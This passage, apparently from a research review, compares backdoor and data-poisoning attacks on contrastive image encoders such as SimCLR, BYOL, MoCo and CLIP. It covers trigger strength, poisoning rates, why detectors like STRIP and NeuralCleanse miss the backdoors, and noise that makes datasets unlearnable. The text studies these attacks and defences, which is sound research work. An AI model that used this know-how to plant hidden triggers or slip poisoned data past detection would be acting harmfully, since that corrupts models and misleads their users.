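In a supervised model, making the trigger stronger raises the success rate to about 100%, where it stays. In the contrastive models, the rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero. The entanglement ratio in the first study also rose and then fell, but it fell earlier, presumably because the classifier still assigns triggered pictures to the target class for a while after they have moved away from its clean pictures.

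Li and colleagues explain that a poisoned picture's trigger has to connect it to other triggered pictures, while the dog in it has to connect it to clean Rottweilers. If the trigger is too weak, the encoder ignores it. If it is too strong, the encoder can match the two views by the trigger alone and ignore the dog, much as SimCLR ignored the small digit next to a large one. Their measurements support this. As the trigger became stronger, the vectors of a picture with and without it shared less and less information, and the attack worked best when they still shared some.

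The weight of the cross term behaves similarly. The product α(1 − α) is 0.25 at α = 0.5 but only 0.09 at α = 0.1 or 0.9.

The best strength differs between methods. In the second study, Li and colleagues also varied the size of the square, which the table gives as a share of the picture's area.

| Share of the picture | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
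| 10% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 22% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 39% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

SimCLR looks like the most vulnerable method when the square covers 2.4% of the picture, but almost immune at 10%, where BYOL and MoCo are at their most vulnerable. Most comparisons use one trigger size for all methods, so they can produce either ranking depending on the size chosen. A rate of 0.0% is also below chance, so the encoder was responding to the large square, apparently by moving the triggered pictures to a region that the classifier assigned to other classes.

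BYOL and MoCo tolerated a larger square than SimCLR, possibly because both have a slowly changing copy of the encoder. But the evidence is a single series of runs, and the paper gives conflicting figures for one row. An appendix gives 33.2% for SimCLR, 49.2% for BYOL and 53.1% for MoCo with what appears to be the same 2.4% square, which reverses the order of SimCLR and MoCo. The appendix figures for MoCo, including its accuracy on clean pictures, are identical to those for SimSiam in the first study, so they may have been copied by mistake.

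### Similar loss curves for poisoned and clean pictures

A supervised model usually learns a trigger much faster than it learns the classes, because a fixed pattern is easier to recognise than a class such as dogs. In the second study, the supervised loss on poisoned pictures often dropped to almost zero within the first few passes through the data, long before the loss on clean pictures did. With SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, the two losses fell at about the same pace, though the loss on poisoned pictures was slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

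Li and colleagues attribute this to the encoder having to learn both the trigger and the dog from the same pictures. But SimCLR's loss doesn't require it to learn both. They used batches of 512 pictures and a temperature of 0.5, so with 1% poison, only about 8 of a poisoned view's 1,022 negatives are also poisoned. An encoder that recognised only the trigger, and put all clean pictures at right angles to the poisoned ones, would have a loss of 4.99 on poisoned views. Separating the poisoned pictures from one another as well would lower the loss only to 4.94.

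A simpler explanation is that shortcuts such as texture make clean images easy to match too. The trigger then gives less of an advantage than it does in supervised training, where the model would otherwise have to learn what a Rottweiler looks like.

### Why defences for supervised models fail

Anti-Backdoor Learning is a defence that relies on the loss falling faster for poisoned pictures than for clean ones. It sets aside the training pictures whose loss falls fastest and makes the model unlearn them. Li and colleagues tested how many poisoned pictures it catches on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is the frequency pattern.

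| Share of training pictures set aside | Poison found, supervised | Poison found, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

Since 1% of the pictures were poisoned, a perfect filter would find all of them in the first row. The actual filter found hardly any for the contrastive model, so a defender who relied on it would leave the backdoor in place.

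But the loss still helps somewhat in telling poisoned pictures from clean ones. Setting aside 5% of the pictures at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones, and the filter caught almost eight times as many. Li and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the low poisoning rate, but that doesn't explain a result so far above chance. Poisoned pictures seem to have a fairly low loss, but not the very lowest.

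Other defences look for poisoned pictures that form a separate group, or examine the finished classifier. SCAn checks whether the vectors of a class look like a mixture of two groups. STRIP lays other images over a picture and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. NeuralCleanse searches for the smallest trigger that would send all pictures to a given class. It raises an alarm if the trigger for one class is unusually small, as indicated by an index above 2. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with a 1% false alarm rate for SCAn and STRIP.

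| Defence | Pattern, supervised | Pattern, contrastive | Square, supervised | Square, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn, triggered pictures found | 66.5% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| STRIP, triggered pictures found | – | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| NeuralCleanse, index | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

Some of these failures have little to do with contrastive training. NeuralCleanse also missed the frequency pattern in the supervised model, where its average index was below the threshold. The results differed clearly between the two models only for the square, which NeuralCleanse found in the supervised model but missed in the contrastive one.

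STRIP also failed on the supervised model with the square, finding 2.4% of the triggered pictures. The attacker had put the square only on pictures that really belonged to the target class. When the attacker also used wrongly labelled pictures from other classes, STRIP found 30.6%. STRIP is therefore weak largely against attacks that don't falsify labels. These include every attack on an unlabelled dataset, but the weakness isn't specific to contrastive training.

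The type of trigger affected SCAn's results about as much as the type of training. When the trigger was the frequency pattern, SCAn detected less than half as much of the poisoned data in the contrastive model as in the supervised one, as entanglement would predict. The gap between the two models was under 9 points with the square trigger.

The contrast is clearer with fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that respond least to clean pictures, on the theory that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary pictures barely activate. In the supervised model, removing about 240 neurons reduced the attack success rate to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive model, the success rate and the accuracy fell together, and eliminating the backdoor required removing almost every neuron. If the encoder uses much the same neurons to represent the trigger and the Rottweiler, pruning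 can't remove one without the other.

The situation had changed little by August 2026. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the defence DEFUSE, write that most detection methods were designed for supervised models and that earlier work had found them ineffective for self-supervised ones. Some newer methods cluster the encoder's vectors, treat the clusters as classes, and then apply a supervised detector.

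## Poisoned positive pairs, and whether negatives weaken them

The square and the frequency pattern appear alongside the target class in both views of a poisoned picture, so the encoder has to learn the connection between trigger and class itself. Other attacks build that connection into the positive pair. One half shows what the attacker wants misclassified and the other shows the target class, so the loss treats the two as the same thing.

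### False captions

In image-text training, the positive for a picture is its caption, so whoever writes the caption chooses the positive. If a photograph of a poodle comes with the caption "a Rottweiler in the park", the loss pulls the picture's vector towards the text about Rottweilers.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) distinguishes two uses of poisoned pairs. In a targeted attack, the attacker gives one photograph false captions so that the model will misclassify it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to random pictures and gives them all captions about the target class. These pictures have little in common except the trigger, so the encoder must detect the trigger to match them to their captions.

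In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP models trained on 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures from the web. A backdoor required poisoning 0.01% of the data, or 300 of 3 million pictures, and a targeted attack required 0.0001%, or three pictures. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean pictures. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a higher attack success rate with 1 million training pairs than with 3 million. The backdoors in *CleanCLIP* (2023) used 1,500 of 3 million pictures, or 0.05%.

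These shares are far below the 0.5% that Saha and colleagues needed without captions, but the numbers of altered pictures are closer. Carlini and Terzis altered 300 for a backdoor, and Saha and colleagues altered about 650.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the false caption adds to a backdoor attack. They trained CLIP on 50,000 captioned pictures, 250 of them poisoned (0.5%, though the paper says 0.05%). The attack success rate was 87.1% when the poisoned pictures showed the target class and had true captions, and 100% when other pictures were used with false captions.

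### Two crops of one picture

Without captions, the positive for one crop of a picture is another crop of the same picture. The attacker can't choose the crops but can influence what they are likely to contain. If a picture shows a poodle and a Rottweiler, one crop may contain only the poodle and the other only the Rottweiler, and the loss then pulls the two crops' vectors together.

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, used this for targeted attacks. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned pictures, all aimed at a single photograph from the downstream task, and did this for ten photographs. The attack succeeded for eight of the ten when the task was STL-10, nine when it was detecting face masks and five when it was classifying satellite images. On STL-10, the similarity between the chosen photograph and pictures of the target class averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 without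 the attack. When they blended the two pictures instead, so that every crop contained some of both, only five, six and two of the ten attacks succeeded on the same three tasks, in that order.

This is much less efficient than using false captions. Liu and colleagues used 500 poisoned pictures to get one photograph misclassified, while Carlini and Terzis needed three, though they used a very different dataset.

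MoCo was about as vulnerable as SimCLR. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, six of ten attacks succeeded on MoCo and eight of ten on SimCLR. On another dataset, eight succeeded on MoCo and seven on SimCLR. Ten trials are too few to show which method is more vulnerable, and Liu and colleagues didn't test BYOL. In another version of the attack, they added a trigger to pictures of other things and paired them with pictures of aeroplanes. The classifier then labelled 96.5% of pictures with the trigger as aeroplanes.

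*CorruptEncoder* (2022) applies the same idea to backdoors. Its attack works better the more likely it is that one crop contains only the target-class object and the other only the trigger.

This seems to contradict the control experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which the attack failed when only one view contained the square. But in that experiment both views came from the same picture of a dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the square. If one crop contains only the trigger and the other only the dog, they have almost nothing in common, and the encoder can lower the loss only by giving them similar vectors. Chen and colleagues make the related point that content appearing in both crops may become a shortcut that weakens the attack.

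Because these attacks depend on cropping, removing or limiting random crops stops most of them, but it also makes the encoder much less accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained SimCLR without random crops, only one attack in ten succeeded, but accuracy on STL-10 fell from 71.5% to 39.1%. Chen and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the picture, which cut the success rate of their own attack from 82.3% to 0.5% but also lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%.

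### The argument that uniformity resists backdoors

A contrastive loss pulls positive pairs together (alignment) and spreads different images apart (uniformity). *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* argues that alignment links the trigger to the target class, because the two appear in the same positive pairs, but that uniformity weakens this link by pushing poisoned images away from one another and from clean images of the target class.

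For SimCLR, the size of this effect depends heavily on the temperature. In a batch of 512 pictures with 1% poison, about 8 of a poisoned view's 1,022 negatives are also poisoned. If these 8 have a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the other negatives have a similarity of 0, the poisoned negatives receive 96% of the total push at temperature 0.1, 30% at 0.2 and 2% at 0.8.

The attack in the paper tries to avoid the effect of uniformity with an optimised trigger, a faint pattern that a network adapts to each picture. The attacker tunes the trigger against simulated contrastive training, so that triggered pictures stay close to the target class while the encoder learns. Since the pattern varies between pictures, uniformity should penalise it less than a fixed square.

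The paper tracked both properties on poisoned pictures while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10. The optimised trigger gave better alignment and clearly worse uniformity than the square or the frequency pattern, and the results for BYOL and SimSiam were similar. These results fit the argument, but they are weak evidence for it, because any successful backdoor gathers the poisoned pictures in one region, which by definition makes their uniformity poor.

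The appendix contains a better test, though two of its tables seem to have been swapped. The table labelled as MoCo results gives a success rate of 90.9% for an encoder with no backdoor, and its second column exactly repeats the default SimCLR result. If these are the results for different temperatures, the attack's success rate against SimCLR was 90.9% at a temperature of 0.1, 91.3% at 0.2, 95.5% at 0.5 and 96.8% at 0.8.

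So the attack worked better when the loss pushed close negatives less, as the uniformity argument implies. But the gain was only 6 points, over a range of temperatures that changes the poisoned negatives' share of the total push from nearly all to almost none in the example above. An attack using a plain square might depend more on the temperature, but the paper didn't test this.

### Whether BYOL should be easier to backdoor

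The BYOL and SimSiam losses have no term that spreads pictures out, so by this argument both methods should be more vulnerable than SimCLR. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, because it counts SimSiam's stop-gradient as a uniformity mechanism. BYOL's predictor may also spread pictures out indirectly, which would make the difference smaller.

The table shows the attack success rates with the optimised trigger.

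| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

BYOL had the highest rate on all three datasets, but only by a few points, and SimSiam had the lowest on two of them. Including the same paper's runs with the square and the frequency pattern gives nine comparisons with SimCLR for each method. BYOL was more vulnerable than SimCLR in six of its nine and SimSiam was in four of its nine, and both counts could easily be due to chance.

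The order also depends on how the attacker prepares the trigger. The figures in the table come from triggers tuned on SimSiam. With triggers tuned on SimCLR, the rates on CIFAR-10 were 91.5% for SimCLR, 87.6% for SimSiam and 78.6% for BYOL, so BYOL went from the most vulnerable method to the least.

Another problem is that the optimised trigger may work without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that it already succeeded 80–90% of the time on encoders trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, because the trigger itself carries features of the target class. Subtracting these rates left 9 to 18 percentage points for the four methods, with BYOL lowest. The order of the methods means little, because an encoder that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

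On ImageNet-100, where clean encoders were fooled less often, the corrected rates were 47.1% for BYOL, 34.0% for MoCo v2, 33.8% for SimCLR and 23.1% for SimSiam. BYOL and SimSiam, the two methods without negatives, had the highest and lowest rates, so the presence of negatives doesn't explain the order.

*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* reports only about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, so the two studies disagree. Dai and colleagues' results provide some support for Chen and colleagues, because the optimised trigger for ImageNet-100 made pictures noticeably more similar to one another even in encoders trained only on clean CIFAR-10.

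Chen and colleagues also suspect that uniformity weakens backdoors late in training. When they ran the CorruptEncoder attack on ImageNet-100, its success rate reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 passes for both MoCo v2 and BYOL, and then often fell. But BYOL has no explicit uniformity term, and its final rate was lower than MoCo v2's, at 20.4% compared with 55.1%. Either BYOL spreads pictures out indirectly, or something else causes the decline. For example, the encoder may get better at representing the rest of the picture.

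### Noisy Alignment

That last possibility is close to the idea behind Chen and colleagues' Noisy Alignment attack, which tries to weaken the poodle features that could otherwise outweigh the square.

Let u be the vector of a target-class picture, scaled to length 1, and v the vector of a triggered picture of something else. Chen and colleagues split v into a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

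v = αu + v⊥, where α = v · u

The cosine similarity between the two pictures is then

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)

In the shelter example, α measures the triggered picture's component along the Rottweiler direction, and v⊥ contains everything else, including the poodle. With α = 0.6 and ‖v⊥‖ = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. It rises to 0.83 if the attacker either doubles α or halves v⊥. Chen and colleagues treat increasing α (alignment) and shrinking v⊥ (compressing "noise") as separate goals, and argue that earlier poisoning attacks pursued only alignment.

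The two are hard to separate mathematically because the cosine depends only on the ratio of ‖v⊥‖ to α, but the split is still useful for comparing attacks. When the square appears only on Rottweilers, training doesn't push the encoder to ignore a poodle next to it. Noisy Alignment instead uses triggered pictures of other things and clean pictures of the target class as positive pairs. To match such a pair, the encoder has to ignore everything in the triggered picture except the trigger. The trigger version of PoisonedEncoder had already used pairs of this kind.

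Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker controls the training and supplies these pairs directly, while each method keeps its own form of loss. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v2 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | CorruptEncoder | 55.1% | 42.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% |
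| ImageNet-100 | pairs supplied directly | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy Alignment | 75.9% | 85.6% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | pairs supplied directly | 69.3% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The two methods with negatives were more vulnerable to CorruptEncoder, the opposite of what one would expect from the uniformity argument. The results for Noisy Alignment show no clear pattern, since SimCLR had the lowest rate on ImageNet-100 but the highest on CIFAR-10.

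The runs with directly supplied pairs are the most informative. On ImageNet-100, all four methods were within 2.4 points of one another, so negatives gave almost no protection once the encoder reliably received the poisoned pairs. The attacker may have supplied more of these pairs than random crops would produce, which could overwhelm a weak protective effect. On CIFAR-10 the rates were lower, and for MoCo v2 even lower than with poisoned data alone, which the paper doesn't explain.

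### The same attacks in a common setup

For their 2026 study of dataset watermarks, Dai and colleagues repeated six poisoning attacks on SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam, with the same network and share of poisoned data each time.

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 with any of the four methods. Dai and colleagues say this is because both attacks assume the target class is missing from the training data, and clean pictures of that class otherwise interfere. This may be true of CorruptEncoder, but it can't be the whole explanation for PoisonedEncoder, because Liu and colleagues got their 96.5% with aeroplanes as the target, and CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 pictures of aeroplanes. Dai and colleagues describe only the version of PoisonedEncoder that targets chosen photographs. If they tested that version on pictures in general, a chance-level result is unsurprising.

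The optimised trigger and Noisy Alignment held up much better. On CIFAR-10, the optimised trigger's results ranged from 90.8% (SimCLR) to 92.8% (BYOL). On ImageNet-100, they were about 10 points lower and fluctuated during training. The table compares the results for Noisy Alignment with those its inventors reported.

| Dataset | Study | MoCo v2 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
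| CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 75.9% | 85.6% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dai and colleagues | over 88% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | over 88% |
| ImageNet-100 | Chen and colleagues | 84.8% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Dai and colleagues | about 85% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The attack also works outside its original setup, but the methods rank differently by vulnerability. On ImageNet-100, SimCLR went from the least vulnerable method in the original study to one of the most vulnerable in the newer one, while the results for MoCo v2 and SimSiam were about the same in both. MoCo v2 had the newer study's lowest attack success rate on ImageNet-100, but it also had by far the weakest features, with 32% accuracy on clean images compared with 43–51% for the others.

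For the watermark, Dai and colleagues also measured how tightly triggered pictures cluster, which uniformity should affect most directly. They took the average cosine similarity among triggered pictures from various classes and subtracted the average among the same pictures without the trigger.

| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | square | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
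| CIFAR-10 | frequency pattern | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | optimised | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy Alignment | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-100 | optimised | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-100 | Noisy Alignment | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

MoCo v2 had the loosest clusters in every row, as one would expect if negatives push triggered pictures apart. SimCLR also uses negatives, but on CIFAR-10 its clusters were about as tight as BYOL's or tighter. Both contrastive methods had clearly looser clusters than the other two methods only with Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100. MoCo v2's loose clusters may therefore come from its queue, temperature or weaker features, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

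A looser cluster also didn't always prevent the attack. With the optimised trigger on CIFAR-10, the increase in similarity for MoCo v2 was little more than half that for the other methods, yet the attack success rate was still above 90%. The triggered pictures don't have to be close together for the attack to succeed, as long as they fall on the target class's side of the classifier's boundary.

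## Making a whole dataset useless for training: SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL compared

A backdoor's success depends on the target class and on the size of the square, which makes SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL hard to compare. The faint noise in He, Zha and Katabi's 2022 study avoids this problem, because it is meant to make the encoder fail on every class. The noise could also keep companies from training on photographs they collected without consent.

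### Noise that makes the task easier

He et al. adjusted an encoder and the noise together to lower the training loss, whereas most attacks on finished classifiers make small changes that raise it. The noise then nearly solves the training task for anyone who later trains on the altered pictures. It works like the colour shortcut in SimCLR, except that it is designed to survive cropping and recolouring.

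Measurements of alignment support this account. After SimCLR trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two views of a poisoned picture was nearly always close to 0. For clean pictures it was as high as 1, so two views of the same picture could get vectors at right angles.

He and colleagues conclude that the noise mainly exploits alignment. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) found that uniformity changes as well. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with 16 kinds of noise and compared the encoder's alignment and uniformity on clean and poisoned pictures. Accuracy was lower when the gap between clean and poisoned pictures was larger, with a correlation of −0.82 for alignment and −0.88 for uniformity. The encoder probably uses the noise both to match views and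 to tell pictures apart, so it gives clean pictures, which have no noise, similar representations.

### Accuracy before and after

He et al. tested two versions of the noise, one that gives every picture its own pattern and one that gives all pictures of a class the same pattern. For the results in the table, they tuned the noise on the same method they then attacked. The figures are linear evaluation accuracies, with the classifier trained on clean pictures.

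| Dataset | Training pictures | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | one pattern per picture | 44.9% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | one pattern per class | 68.0% | 61.9% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | clean | 63.6% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | random noise | 58.5% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
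| CIFAR-100 | one pattern per picture | 19.9% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | one pattern per class | 34.7% | 41.9% | 39.2% |

Random noise within the same limits lowered accuracy by at most 5.4 points, so the damage comes from the structure of the noise rather than its strength. On ImageNet-100, He and colleagues attacked only SimCLR, and its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 48.2%.

Separate patterns did far more damage than shared ones to SimCLR and MoCo v2, while shared patterns did slightly more damage to BYOL. Negatives could explain this difference. If many Rottweilers carry the same pattern, SimCLR can't tell them apart by the pattern and still has to use the dogs themselves, much as it still used the photographs when many of them carried the same digit. BYOL doesn't have to tell pictures apart, so a shared pattern works just as well for it as a separate one. But this can't be the whole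 explanation. Far fewer pictures share each pattern on CIFAR-100, which should have narrowed the gap for MoCo v2, but the gap grew from 7 points to 20.

### Noise designed for supervised training

He and colleagues also tested two earlier attacks, whose noise depends on the class labels, on CIFAR-10. "Unlearnable examples" reduced a supervised network's accuracy to 19.9% but left SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL at about 91%. "Adversarial poisoning" reduced the supervised network to 8.7% and the three self-supervised methods to between 79% and 82%.

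Wang and colleagues got a much lower figure for SimCLR under adversarial poisoning, 48.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from the linear classifier, which they trained on poisoned pictures. When they trained it on clean ones, attacks designed for supervised learning did less harm, while the noise of He and colleagues did about as much harm as before. Adversarial poisoning would therefore be little threat to the dog shelter, which has its own clean photographs, but it might be a threat to a company that has only the altered pictures. Even with the classifier trained on poisoned pictures, ten of the 13 attacks not based on a contrastive loss left SimCLR above 86%.

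Noise tuned on contrastive learning also does little against supervised training when each picture has its own pattern. Wang and colleagues trained a supervised network on pictures with noise tuned on SimCLR, and it reached 94.5% accuracy, one point below the result on clean data. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) likewise found that noise made for either kind of training does not work against the other. A company could therefore get around the protection by labelling the pictures. Patterns shared within a class prevent this, since they reduced supervised accuracy to about 10%, but whoever adds them needs to know the classes.

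### Whether a momentum encoder adds robustness

He et al. credit the momentum encoder with making MoCo and BYOL more robust, because the noise then has to make two views agree when different networks encode them, which is harder than when one network encodes both.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this if we take the strongest attack on each method. SimCLR lost 46.9 points, MoCo v2 lost 36.7 and BYOL lost 35.3. On CIFAR-100, however, the losses were 43.7, 43.4 and 26.1 points. MoCo v2 lost about as much as SimCLR despite its momentum encoder, and only BYOL lost much less. With shared patterns on CIFAR-10, SimCLR was the most robust of the three.

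Each method also faced different noise in these comparisons, so a method can look robust simply because the noise tuned on it was weak. He and colleagues also tried each noise on all three methods, which helps separate the robustness of the method from the strength of the noise. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with one noise pattern per picture.

| Noise tuned on | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
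|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| MoCo v2 | 54.9% | 55.1% | 71.1% |
| BYOL | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% |

Noise tuned on SimCLR hardly worked against MoCo v2 and BYOL, the two methods with a momentum encoder. Noise tuned on MoCo v2 hurt SimCLR and MoCo v2 equally, and noise tuned on BYOL hurt BYOL most. Shared patterns transferred much better between methods. The three methods scored within 5 points of one another whichever one He and colleagues tuned the patterns on, and BYOL always scored lowest.

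Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their own training runs and added SimSiam, which has neither negatives nor a momentum encoder. On CIFAR-100, the four methods reached between 63.7% and 67.9% without poisoning, and these accuracies with it:

| Noise tuned on | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 10.5% | 30.7% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| MoCo | 15.2% | 13.4% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
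| BYOL | 29.7% | 35.5% | 35.7% | 29.5% |

The first row supports part of the original claim. SimSiam fell along with SimCLR, while BYOL and MoCo held up better, so the difference comes from the momentum encoder and not the negatives. But this advantage nearly vanishes in the second row, where the attacker accounts for a momentum encoder. The third row suggests why BYOL stood out on CIFAR-100 in the original study. Noise tuned on BYOL was weak against every method there, and BYOL fell to 16.4% when the noise came from MoCo. He et al. report no such cross-test on CIFAR-100, so they couldn't have noticed this.

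How the attacker tunes the noise matters as much as which method they tune it on. Ordinary training doesn't pass gradients through the momentum encoder, but the noise is present in both views, so the attacker can account for its effect on both networks. Doing so lowered MoCo v2's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% and BYOL's from 79.9% to 59.6%. An attacker who overlooked this would have concluded that momentum encoders offer strong protection.

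So a momentum encoder gives a victim significant protection only if the attacker wrongly assumed the victim wouldn't use one and designed the noise without it.

### Removing the noise

Someone who wants to train on altered pictures can try to destroy the noise first. He and colleagues tested several countermeasures on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. (The undefended figure for shared patterns is 0.9 points higher here than in their main results.)

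| Countermeasure | One pattern per picture | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Slight blurring | 47.8% | 87.9% |
| Slight random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Adversarial training teaches the encoder to give nearly the same output when the pixels change slightly, which also makes the noise less effective. It had been the best defence for supervised networks, but it lowers accuracy somewhat even on clean data.

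Matrix completion, which He and colleagues proposed, did better. It treats the picture as a table of pixel values, deletes a quarter of them at random and fills the gaps from the broad pattern of the rest. This mostly preserves a dog's outline but removes most of the fine noise, which fits no broad pattern. With matrix completion, SimCLR came within about 6 percentage points of the 91.8% it reaches on clean data, even against the stronger noise.

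The test favoured the defender because the noise wasn't tuned to survive matrix completion. He et al. had already tuned it to survive the usual cropping and recolouring, and an attacker might be able to do the same for a known defence. But a person protecting their own photographs must choose one kind of noise before publishing them, while the company can choose its countermeasure afterwards.

### Stronger noise

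Wang and colleagues also produced the noise without any contrastive training, by adding the strong alterations that SimCLR uses to existing attacks on supervised networks. On ImageNet-100, one version reduced the accuracy of SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam from 62–66% to 4.7–7.5%. These figures come from classifiers trained on poisoned pictures, and training the classifiers on clean pictures would recover part of the loss.

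*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method first presented in 2024. It blurs the images in each class with a filter specific to that class, then partly undoes the blur, which leaves a trace across the whole image. On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 9.3% for SimCLR, from 75.5% to 10.6% for MoCo v3, from 75.3% to 11.6% for BYOL and from 70.7% to 7.8% for SimSiam. MoCo v3 and BYOL, which use a momentum encoder, again did slightly better, but all four encoders were close to useless. This small advantage isn't consistent, since MoCo had the lowest accuracy of the four in another of Wang and colleagues' attacks on the same dataset.

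Huang and colleagues also reran the original attack and found it weaker than previously reported on CIFAR-10 but stronger on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 73.1% accuracy, far above the 44.9% that He and colleagues reported and the 38.7% that Wang and colleagues found. On ImageNet-100 it reached 18.8%, compared with 48.2% in the original study, but Huang and colleagues used a fifth of the pictures for this test, which may explain much of the difference.

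Researchers are still debating why such noise works. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures still get over 30% right, while deep networks can fall to 10%. They therefore reject the common view that the noise is just a pattern a linear classifier could pick up. They found that effective noise reduces the information that a network's features of a poisoned picture share with its features of the clean original. The reduction was larger in deeper networks, which the noise also harmed more. Their main evidence comes from supervised networks, but it is consistent with the gaps that Wang and colleagues measured in SimCLR.

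### Whether the protection survives in practice

The attack works only if almost the whole dataset is poisoned. He et al. poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10, adding a separate pattern to each poisoned picture, and compared SimCLR's accuracy with that of an encoder trained only on the remaining clean pictures.

| Share poisoned | All pictures | Clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
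| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

When most pictures are poisoned, the poisoned ones damage the encoder, and the company would do better to throw them away. A hospital that publishes its own collection of X-rays could use this effect. When only 20% are poisoned, they make practically no difference. One person among millions on a photo site can't spoil the encoder and can at best hope that their own pictures contribute nothing to it. We can't tell from average accuracy over ten classes whether a face recognition system would still recognise that person.

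*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the effect usually disappears when altered and clean pictures are mixed. The paper proposes noise that raises the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, and reports that this noise still works in mixed data.

Pretrained networks are a more serious problem, because by 2026 few companies need to train from random weights. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise came from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, which extends the approach of He and colleagues to supervised training. The network reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 84.1% on clean pictures, whereas a network trained from scratch on the protected pictures reached 10.7%. In *Channel-Level Semantic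 Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the early layers of a pretrained network weakens such noise further. They think these layers respond to the structure of natural images and filter out whatever doesn't resemble it.

Both groups then designed noise to overcome this. Li and colleagues' version held the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 14.4%, although very strong JPEG compression brought it back to 68.1%. Both studies fine-tuned with labels, so it is unclear how much a pretrained encoder would help someone who continued training with SimCLR or BYOL on protected pictures. If the early layers do filter out the noise, the encoder should help in that case too.

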